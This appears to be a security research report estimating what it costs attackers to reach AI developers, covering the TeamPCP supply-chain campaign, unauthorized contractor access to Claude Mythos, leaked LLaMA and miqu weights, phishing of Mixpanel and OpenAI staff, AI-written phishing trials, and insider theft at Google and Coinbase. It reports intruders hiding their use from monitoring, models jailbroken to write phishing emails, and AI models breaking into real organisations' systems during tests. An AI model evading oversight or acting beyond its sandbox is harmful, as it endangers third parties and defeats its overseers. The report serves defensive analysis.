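If TeamPCP spent $1 million, RAND's maximum budget for an OC3 attacker, the fixed cost was $1,000 for each of the 1,000 organisations in the police estimate, or about $400 for each of Hudson Rock's 2,488 domains. If the campaign cost only $100,000, those figures fall to $100 and about $40.

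The extra work, *v*, does not shrink as the number of victims grows. Someone has to search the stolen files for useful keys, log in before the owner cancels them and find a way to make money from the access. This may be one reason so few of the 2,500 organisations have reported a theft like Mercor's.

The low average also applies only to attackers who will accept any victims. A spy who wants one particular developer's secrets has to pay for the whole campaign, which costs closer to $1 million than $1,000, and hope that the developer installs the package in time. Shared suppliers improve the spy's odds, because breaking into a company like Mercor may expose several developers at once.

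The fixed cost seems to be falling too. In May, the source code of the group's self-spreading malware appeared online, and TeamPCP offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest supply-chain attack with it, so contestants did not have to write their own. An autonomous agent carried out the original token theft at Trivy, and in October the attacker started with a key that LiteLLM had published. These cases support Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' judgement that even the weakest attackers can now attack through compromised packages.

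Attacking so many organisations did increase the risk of punishment. Several security firms alerted the authorities, and Australian police and the FBI began investigating in April, according to ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), a transcript of their press conference. Private researchers traced one of the two suspects through leaked passwords and a decade-old gaming profile, according to Otto's *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (2026). The men face 14 charges between them. One charge concerns criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more, according to Martin's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (2026).

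But the attackers can also spread the cost of the penalty across many victims. If an attacker would pay $400,000 to avoid punishment (an invented figure), even certain conviction adds only $400 per victim to the cost of attacking 1,000 victims. Many attackers face no such risk. Graeme Marshall, a commander in the Australian Federal Police, said that the hackers his force deals with are typically in countries where it cannot arrest them.

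The victims pay far more than the attackers do. Police put the worldwide clean-up cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, or well over $100,000 per organisation if their count of about 1,000 is right. The makers of Trivy and LiteLLM, who give this software away, probably bear only a small part of that cost, so they have less reason than their users to pay to prevent the next attack. Yet both LiteLLM incidents began with leaked access that a software maker had failed to cut off.

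## Claude Mythos Preview: entry through a contractor

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at hacking. In testing, the model had found thousands of zero-days in widely used software and written working exploits for them. Anthropic first let selected companies use it to find and fix their own flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private Discord group, including one who worked for an Anthropic contractor, began using Mythos without permission.

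Bloomberg News first reported the access on 21 April, and most public information about it comes from that report. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The access itself is therefore fairly certain, but the account of how the group got in depends more heavily on one unnamed source.

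### A login, a guess and some leaked data

The group collects information about unreleased AI models. Its members used bots to search public websites for stray references to them, according to Techopedia's *Anthropic's Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*. The contractor in the group worked for a firm that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The contractor's login gave access to a system that Anthropic reserves for outside suppliers. Techopedia's sources say this system was separate from the API that ordinary customers use.

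The group still had to find Mythos. Two weeks after the poisoned LiteLLM releases appeared, members guessed its online address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. They reportedly learned some of those naming habits from the data stolen from Mercor, but they may not have needed it. The group was already gathering similar clues from public sources, and the contractor had probably seen the addresses of older models at work.

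Guessing the model's address shouldn't have helped someone whose account had no permission to use it. It worked, which suggests that the contractor's login was not limited to the models the job required. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds that the intruders exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to suppliers who did security testing. If that is right, Anthropic would also have had trouble telling apart the users of a shared account.

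### Two weeks of harmless requests

The group used Mythos regularly from launch day and still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Members gave it simple jobs, such as building websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that they avoided cybersecurity tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice the group. Bloomberg's source said the members were curious and meant no harm.

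Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's environment, wording that suggests it learned of the problem from Bloomberg and not from its own monitoring. It told Euronews (2026) that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity outside the supplier's environment, but this was an early finding, given only a day after the story broke. Anthropic did not name the supplier, and it had not yet said when the access took place or whether anyone had removed data.

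The group gained access to a restricted model. Nobody has reported that it obtained the weights, Anthropic's source code or access to the company's internal systems. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, but Hackread notes no confirmed evidence of this.

Even so, someone else could have done serious damage with two weeks of access to Mythos. According to The Next Web, Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had complete, working attacks by morning. Cancelling a user's login doesn't take away any zero-days they have already found with the model.

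### What the access cost

| Component | What the group needed |
|---|---|
| Money | No reported payment |
| Time | Entry on launch day, after earlier work collecting clues |
| Skill | Familiarity with Anthropic's naming habits; no reported software flaw |
| Prior access | A working login at a contractor |
| Risk | Mostly the contractor's: a lost job and possible prosecution |

"The Mythos breach didn't require a sophisticated attack," Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security firm Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE. The group tried several approaches before one worked, but each failed attempt cost it almost nothing, so the expected penalty made up nearly all of the expected cost per success. Keeping to harmless requests lowered the expected penalty by making detection less likely.

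The login was the hardest thing to get, and one member of this group happened to have one already. Outsiders without such a member would have to deceive or bribe someone. The group seems to have had an amateur's budget, but having an insider would put it in RAND's OC3 class.

The group also did not need to make money from its access. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck compared Anthropic's publicity for Mythos to a challenge in a hacking contest, where getting in is the prize. Describing a model as too dangerous to release probably attracts people who will try to break in without being paid.

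### Two earlier leaks of weights

Partners had leaked models before, including the model weights in two well-known cases. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it judged case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process. The leaker probably had approved access, since Meta was already sending the files to outsiders and nobody needed to break into its systems.

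The second leak involved the French developer Mistral AI. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, confirmed the connection within days and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a compressed version of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. It carried a hidden watermark, which can help a developer trace a leaked copy but didn't prevent people from downloading it.

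Each leaker needed little more than the time to upload some files, and neither company could recall the copies. Neither company was guarding its model as closely as Anthropic was guarding Mythos, and Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download less than five months after the first leak. The two cases are therefore poor evidence of how hard it is to steal closely held weights, but they show what can happen once a partner has a copy.

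Anthropic's suppliers appear to have been able to use the model only on machines they didn't control, so a disloyal contractor could share a login but couldn't leak the weights. Giving partners access to a hosted model instead of the weights therefore limits what each of them can leak.

### Every partner adds people

Project Glasswing began with 11 outside launch partners (including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase) and about 40 other organisations. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at these companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen".

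Nevo's calculation about employees supports him even if nearly everyone at the partners is trustworthy. If 2,000 people can use a model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in (invented numbers), the chance that at least one does is about 18%. With 6,000 people, it rises to about 45%. The developer doesn't hire these people, manage their laptops or decide when they lose their accounts.

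Lindner warned about Glasswing companies, but the Discord group got in through a supplier. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic uses a small number of outside firms to help develop its models. These firms don't appear on a public list of launch partners, and they may need access before anyone else because they test unfinished models. A developer that counts only its chosen customers will underestimate how many people can reach a restricted model.

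By June, Anthropic had expanded access to Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. US officials were so worried about one partner, a South Korean telecommunications company, that they considered export controls. They held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access, according to an article published by the office of US Representative Liccardo.

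Later that month, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's newest models. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos that concerns about unauthorised Chinese access were among the reported reasons. Lindner had already concluded in April that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China had too. That was a guess, but a reasonable one to plan around, because a state could copy the group's approach and would be much less likely to show the results to a reporter.

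### One testing firm, four developers

A partner shared by several developers creates a further weakness. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google learned that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. All four had used test environments from Irregular, a Tel Aviv company previously called Pattern Labs. Its co-founder Dan Lahav helped write RAND's 2024 study.

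The models were supposed to practise hacking inside a closed simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. No outsider attacked Irregular. The company told the broadcaster CNBC that the incidents all came from the same problem and involved no sophisticated attack, according to *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic has not named the supplier in the Mythos case, and there is no reason to assume it was Irregular.

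For roughly six months, neither Anthropic nor the supplier noticed that a model had broken into a real company's systems. Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a separate break-in on 21 July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth case in August, which dated from January.

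Irregular told all four developers about the problem in late July, but they announced it publicly at different times over seven weeks, with Google last, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. In early August, when only three developers had come forward, Irregular refused to say whether other clients were affected, as Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

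An attacker who got into a firm like this could reach several developers with one break-in, as the thieves at Mercor may have done. The models at such a firm are also unusually dangerous, because developers normally switch off their cybersecurity safeguards for these tests. Yet Irregular was small compared with its customers. It had raised $80 million and was valued at $450 million.

Developers can't easily spread this work among more suppliers. Sandeep Bhimireddy, who runs the startup Von AI, described Irregular, the nonprofit METR and Apollo Research as among the few organisations able to do such advanced testing. Anthropic was preparing test records to share with METR when it found its fourth incident. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes METR and Apollo among the assessors it discusses.

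Outside evaluators may soon get much deeper access. Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's November agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Each step towards keeping that promise adds people who could do what the Mythos contractor did. But shutting evaluators out would also be risky, since Anthropic might never have found the January break-in if it hadn't been gathering records for METR.

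## Mixpanel and OpenAI: a deceptive text message to a supplier's staff

In November 2025, an attacker used deceptive text messages to get into Mixpanel, a company that analyses how people use websites, and copied contact details of some OpenAI customers. The attacker apparently started with only phone numbers, whereas the Discord group that reached Mythos had a member with a contractor's login.

The technique is phishing, which means sending a message that tricks someone into clicking a link, opening a file or giving away a password. Unlike a briber, the attacker doesn't have to pay the employee, and the employee usually doesn't know they have helped.

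### What the attacker took

OpenAI used Mixpanel to study how people used the website where API customers manage their accounts. The two companies' statements, Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* and OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), give most of the known dates. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the date Mixpanel publicly disclosed the incident.

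| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 November | Mixpanel detects the text-message campaign |
| 9 November | Mixpanel learns that an attacker has exported customer data, according to OpenAI |
| 25 November | Mixpanel gives OpenAI a copy of the affected data |
| 26 November | OpenAI announces the incident and begins notifying customers |
| 27 November | Mixpanel announces it |
| 19 December | OpenAI adds that the data covered some ChatGPT users as well as API users |

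Mixpanel told OpenAI at some point that it was investigating, but OpenAI did not see whose details were in the stolen data until 16 days after the theft was discovered. OpenAI disclosed the theft publicly a day later.

The stolen data included names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and the ID numbers of users and their organisations. OpenAI said the attacker got no conversations, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details, so the company saw no need for customers to change their keys. Nobody could use the stolen data to run a model at a customer's expense.

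The data was more useful for further phishing, which OpenAI warned its customers about. It listed people with accounts on OpenAI's API site, some of whom presumably manage their employers' API keys. A criminal who knows a customer's name, organisation ID and browser can write a much more believable message posing as OpenAI.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them. Those steps protect future data but not the data the attacker had already copied. OpenAI could have limited the loss by sending Mixpanel less data, since counting visits to a web page doesn't require the visitor's name.

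Mixpanel did not explain how the attacker used the text messages to get the data. It reset every employee's password, which suggests that the messages went to staff and that at least one person gave a password away. It hasn't said how many people the attacker deceived or what besides a password protected their accounts. Other Mixpanel customers lost data too, though the full extent is disputed. Hackers reportedly tried to extort money from Pornhub over stolen data, but Mixpanel denied being at fault for that theft, according to The Record.

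### Attempts on the developers' own staff

The best-documented attempt to phish a frontier developer's employees failed. In May 2024, a suspected Chinese group known as SweetSpecter emailed some of OpenAI's staff, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Each email carried a file that would have given the group control of the employee's computer. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the company learned of the campaign from an outside tip and found that its filters had kept the emails out of staff's work accounts. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reported that OpenAI disclosed the attempt on 9 October.

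The attempt was small and probably cheap. In its *Security Brief*, Proofpoint, an email security company, counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading US AI organisation. The group used a free email account and a variant of an old, widely available hacking tool. Proofpoint thought the likely aim was private information about generative AI, but could not say with high confidence which state's interests the group served.

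SweetSpecter also wrote to employees' personal email addresses, which a company's filters don't cover. OpenAI described the whole campaign as a failure, but it only described blocking emails sent to work addresses. An employee who opens a malicious attachment at home on a laptop that also holds work documents could still give the attacker a way in.

Attackers also pose as AI developers' employees to deceive other people. Proofpoint describes a campaign that tried to steal access to US policy researchers' cloud accounts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*). The targets were experts on AI policy, according to Stan (2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). Such experts may hold private correspondence with the labs, and they have good reason to answer a message from someone who claims to work at one.

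These cases are a poor guide to how often phishing succeeds, because a company has good reason to announce an attack it blocked and may never learn about one that worked. The developers seem to take the threat seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they have been recruiting former intelligence staff.

### What AI-written phishing costs

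Researchers can measure success rates more reliably by sending harmless phishing emails themselves. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of personalised AI phishing, which covered all 7,741 employees of a German university.

The researchers found public information about 4,010 of the employees. AI models wrote a personalized email to each of 3,310 of these people, and a security researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each email. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by a human and the other by an AI model.

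| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by a human | 100 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |

The AI-written personal emails cost about three cents each, including the search for information. At a 10% click rate, that comes to about 30 cents per click. The human got more than twice as many clicks per email but needed almost 12 hours to write 100 emails.

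Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, while *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from their research institute, BIFOLD, says it raised the rate by a factor of 2.4. Both figures probably exaggerate the effect, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information about them, who may use email differently from the others. Generic emails also went to 600 people with public information, about 6% of whom clicked. Personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of only about 1.7 compared with that group, although the subgroups behind this figure are small.

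The employees with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on a personal email, at 6.3% compared with more than 12% for the others. When the models had more facts, they tended to paraphrase those facts more vaguely. A well-known researcher at an AI lab is therefore not necessarily an easier target for this kind of automated attack.

The absolute click rates are probably lower than an attacker would get in an ordinary workplace. The university trains its staff regularly and had warned them a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. The researchers also used small models that ran on their own hardware and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The university told its spam filter to let the emails through, but this probably raised the click rates very little, because its commercial filters flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers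 tested them.

Staff at smaller companies may be more likely to fall for deceptive messages. Czybik and colleagues cite a trial by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 recipients, in which click rates for AI-written emails exceeded 30%, particularly at smaller companies. Many of AI developers' suppliers are small.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested a different group, 108 older volunteers in California. The researchers sent them 268 AI-written emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the messages more convincing. Commercial models would write such emails, however. Of the six tested, Claude and GPT-5 complied least often, while each of the other four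 complied at least 70% of the time with one or more types of request.

An earlier trial produced much higher numbers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people, recruited mostly around universities, into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails from 54% each, and AI emails checked by a human from 56%. The automated emails cost about four cents each, while a comparable handwritten email took 34 minutes. In studies from the year before, AI had needed human help to match experts. A journal published the trial in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026).

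The gap between 54% and 10% probably has several causes. The participants in the 2024 trial had told the researchers what they studied and were expecting targeted marketing emails, and nobody had warned them about phishing. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The German trial is a better guide to how people respond when a stranger writes to them at work.

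Clicking a link also doesn't mean an attacker would have gained access. No one in these trials was asked for a real password, and some people who click will close the page when they see a login form.

AI reduces costs most for criminals who write to thousands of people. Phishing was already cheap for an attacker who wants one developer's secrets. In the German trial, 12 hours of skilled work produced 24 clicks, so even at a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, each click would cost about $50. An attacker with one target might still prefer to write by hand until automated emails work as well as the human's did in that trial.

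### Twilio and Cloudflare

In July 2022, employees at two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, received similar text messages, probably from the same attackers. Twilio provides messaging services to other businesses, and Cloudflare protects and speeds up websites. The messages linked to fake versions of each company's login page, and employees at both companies entered their passwords.

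At Twilio, the attackers used the passwords to enter internal tools and reach customer data. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) counts 209 affected customers out of more than 270,000, as well as 93 users of Authy, its login-security app. The company discovered the break-in on 4 August and last observed intruder activity on 9 August. The same people had probably deceived a Twilio employee by telephone in June, but that time the company ended their access within 12 hours.

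At least 76 Cloudflare employees received messages in less than a minute, and three entered their passwords, according to the company's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022). The attackers tried to log in with those passwords and failed, because every Cloudflare employee also needs a hardware security key, a small physical device, to log in.

Many companies use a temporary code as the second step of a login. A deceived employee can type that code into a fake page, and the attacker can use it before it expires. A security key works only with the genuine site's address, so an employee who believes the fake page is real still can't give the attacker a usable response.

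The attackers had working passwords at both Twilio and Cloudflare, and Cloudflare said its security key requirement stopped them. Twilio's response supports this explanation, since it gave security keys to all its employees after the attack. But the companies differed in other ways that may have affected the outcome, and Cloudflare's account promotes security products that it sells.

### The chance that someone is deceived

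Cloudflare's figures show why a company can't rely on its staff to spot every deceptive message. Nevo's calculation about employees who leak weights works for deceived employees too. If *n* people receive a message and each has a chance *p* of giving away a password, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Three out of 76 makes *p* about 3.9%. The table shows the result for groups of different sizes, and what would happen if training cut the rate by half or by 90%.

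| People who receive the message | At Cloudflare's rate | Rate cut by half | Rate cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 18% | 4% |
| 50 | 87% | 63% | 18% |
| 100 | 98% | 86% | 33% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 55% |

If people give up their passwords as often as Cloudflare's staff did, an attacker who texts 18 of them has a better than even chance of getting at least one password. SweetSpecter wrote to fewer than ten people at OpenAI. If nine emails had reached them and worked as often as the text messages did at Cloudflare, the group would have had about a 30% chance of success.

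Three cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate for messages like these could reasonably be anywhere from about 1.4% to 11%, but even at 1.4%, an attacker who reaches 100 people has roughly a three in four chance of deceiving at least one. The formula also assumes that employees act independently. One person who recognises the trick can warn the rest, which lowers the risk, while an unusually convincing message raises it for everyone.

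To keep the risk below 5% when 100 people receive a message, a company would have to reduce *p* to about 1 in 2,000. That is 77 times lower than the rate at Cloudflare, a security company that trains all its staff to report suspicious messages.

There is no good evidence that training can achieve anything close to this. Czybik and colleagues cite some studies in which training helped and others in which it had little effect. At the university they studied, 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked in two exercises in 2024, compared with 4.1% for a similar generic email in the new trial. Even if training caused the whole drop, which they doubt, it cut the click rate by less than half.

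Training is more useful for getting people to report an attack quickly. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the messages within about a minute of the first ones. The company blocked the fake site on work devices almost immediately and warned all employees within ten minutes. It did not punish the three who had entered their passwords, because it wants people to admit such mistakes. But it took 47 minutes to finish resetting the stolen passwords, which the attackers had received as soon as the employees typed them. Without the security keys, the attackers might have had time to get in.

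When employees use security keys, deceiving one of them is much less likely to give an attacker access. If a stolen password works only one time in a thousand (an invented figure), and 100 people receive the message and are deceived at Cloudflare's rate, the chance of a break-in falls from 98% to about 0.4%. Issuing keys takes money and effort, but unlike training, it doesn't rely on every employee spotting every deceptive message.

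Keys protect only the login. They don't stop an employee from opening a harmful file, as SweetSpecter wanted OpenAI's staff to do, or from explaining a training method to a friendly caller. They also protect only the company that uses them, so OpenAI could give a key to every employee and still lose customer data through Mixpanel, unless it required the same protection from every supplier that holds such data.

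## Google and Coinbase: employees who steal and contractors who are bribed

An insider is an employee or contractor who knowingly misuses access that a company gave them, whereas Mixpanel's employees apparently didn't know they were helping a thief. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential documents about AI supercomputers for more than 11 months without being bribed. At Coinbase, criminals paid support workers to hand over customers' details.

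### What Ding copied and how Google found out

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs the data centres where it trains its AI models. His job entitled him to read confidential documents about those data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded such documents to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. They covered Google's own AI chips, the systems that connect thousands of chips, and the software that assigns work to them, but did not include model weights.

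Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, taken by the former Google engineer, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which probably covers only the material that prosecutors called trade secrets. Even the larger count averages fewer than four documents a day, so a limit on the speed of outgoing data would not have stopped him.

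| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding makes his first upload |
| 13 June 2022 | Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, begins emailing him about a job as its technology chief |
| 2 May 2023 | The main series of uploads ends |
| 24 November 2023 | Ding pitches his own start-up, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files from China, which Google detects |
| 8 December 2023 | He signs a statement that he has deleted all his copies |
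| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing pitch, suspends his access and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing |

Google monitored transfers out of its network, restricted the most sensitive documents to staff who needed them, and checked whether employees logged in from the places where they scanned their badges. Ding's way of copying the files helped him avoid immediate detection. In December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China.

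Google eventually caught him through its own logs, but it didn't search them for the earlier uploads until 19 months after the first one. It also believed the statement he signed on 8 December. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which means he did so after signing.

The only price in the indictment is the salary that the start-up Rongshu offered Ding to run its technology, 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. The emails began three weeks after his first upload. The theft itself cost him almost nothing, because he already had access and needed no unusual skill.

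### A conviction that shrank

On 29 January 2026, a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven were for economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August and upheld the rest, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had relied on Ding's plans in late 2023 to work with Chinese state bodies, but Chhabria didn't think those plans could prove what Ding had intended when he uploaded the files months earlier. At most, they suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", he wrote, according to MLex's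 *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Ding could have received up to ten years on each theft count. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one year minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. It cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction.

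In October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities linked to the venture capital firm that funded it, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). China's government objected.

The case is mainly useful as evidence of how easily an insider can steal AI secrets. A feeble, disorganised thief took 14,000 pages from one of the world's best-defended companies, though the documents were apparently much harder to use than to steal. The case reveals little about what a state would pay for such secrets, because the court found no evidence that a state had asked for these.

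### xAI's claims about a departing engineer

Disputes like this also arise when researchers move between American developers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data and fraud. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI sues engineer for allegedly taking secrets to OpenAI* (2025) reports that the company alleges he stole secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to a new job at OpenAI, which was not a defendant.

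xAI also alleges that Li sold about $7 million of company stock three days before quitting. It says he later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

A month later, xAI also sued OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees to get xAI's secrets, and had used generous pay to entice two of them to steal source code (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2025). If that were true, the pay would have been a bribe. But Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and later dismissed an amended version. She found that xAI was presenting "routine" parts of hiring, such as questions about past projects, as attempts to obtain secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats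 X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Her rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and don't settle whether Li took anything.

A rival can often get know-how legally by hiring the person who has it, but this is expensive when that person already owns millions of dollars in stock. Bribing that person would also be expensive, so criminals trying to save money have good reason to approach people who earn much less.

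### The bribes at Coinbase

The case of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, helps to estimate the price of a bribe at an AI developer because both kinds of company give customer records to outsourced support staff. A support worker's pay depends mainly on the local job market and hardly at all on what the client sells.

Coinbase announced on 15 May 2025 that criminals had bribed a group of its overseas support agents. The agents had copied customers' names, addresses, phone numbers, images of identity documents and account histories. They had no access to passwords or to customers' money. The criminals wanted to use the data to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency.

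| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Customers affected | 69,461 |
| Start of the theft, according to a filing in the US state of Maine | 26 December 2024 |
| Date of the ransom email | 11 May 2025 |
| Ransom demanded | $20 million |
| Ransom paid | None |
| Coinbase's first estimate of its costs | $180 million to $400 million |

Instead of paying the criminals, Coinbase offered a $20 million reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. Its estimate of the total cost, including repayments to customers who were deceived, works out to between $2,600 and $5,800 per person affected.

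Coinbase told investors that its security monitoring had caught some of the agents in the months before the ransom email and that it had fired them, but this did not recover the stolen data. Reuters reported in June 2025 that at least part of the theft happened at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, where staff in India caught an employee photographing a work screen with a personal phone. A control that only monitors files leaving the network would not detect this.

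Coinbase hasn't published the size of the bribes. Customers who sued TaskUs allege that the criminals paid $200 per photograph. If each photograph showed one customer's records, photographs of all 69,461 customers' records would have cost almost $14 million, an implausible amount to spend before demanding a $20 million ransom. The criminals may have paid that rate for only some customers, or the allegation may be wrong.

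A chatbot user's records would probably be worth less to this kind of criminal than a cryptocurrency owner's details, because private conversations are harder to turn into money. A spy interested in a particular user might pay far more.

### Published prices for insiders

Prices for insider help come from court cases, police statements, security companies and the criminals themselves. Many are only offers, which show what an attacker was willing to pay, or claimed to be. A completed payment is much better evidence of what an insider would accept.

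These are payments that courts or police have described:

| Period | Who received the money | Amount | What the payer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | Employees of the US phone company AT&T | More than $1 million in total, including $428,500 to one person | Help unlocking about 1.9 million phones |
| 2014–2015 | A Twitter employee | About $242,000, including a luxury watch | Private information about critics of the Saudi government |
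| 2022–2025 | An executive at the US defence contractor L3Harris | About $1.3 million | Eight components of secret hacking tools |
| 2025 | A technician at C&M Software, which connects Brazilian banks to payment systems | About $2,800 | A password and help inside the system |

The Brazilian technician was by far the cheapest to bribe. São Paulo police said that he sold his password and then ran commands for the thieves, who stole more than $100 million from financial institutions. The bribe must have been a tiny part of the operation's cost, since the thieves also needed people who understood the payment system and could launder the money.

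Peter Williams, the L3Harris executive, sold finished products rather than access to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies the sanctions against the broker as the first under a US law on trade secret theft, which the State Department later used against Ding's company. Williams received about $160,000 per component, which suggests that a well-paid insider with valuable secrets can expect far more than a technician.

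The next table lists offers for which no one has confirmed a payment.

| Date | Who received the offer | Amount | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A Tesla employee | Up to $1 million | The employee reported it, and the FBI arrested the man who made it |
| 2021 | Staff at US phone companies | Up to $20,000 a week | Unknown |
| 2024 | Staff at T-Mobile and Verizon | $300 for each customer's phone number moved to another SIM card | Some recipients published the messages |
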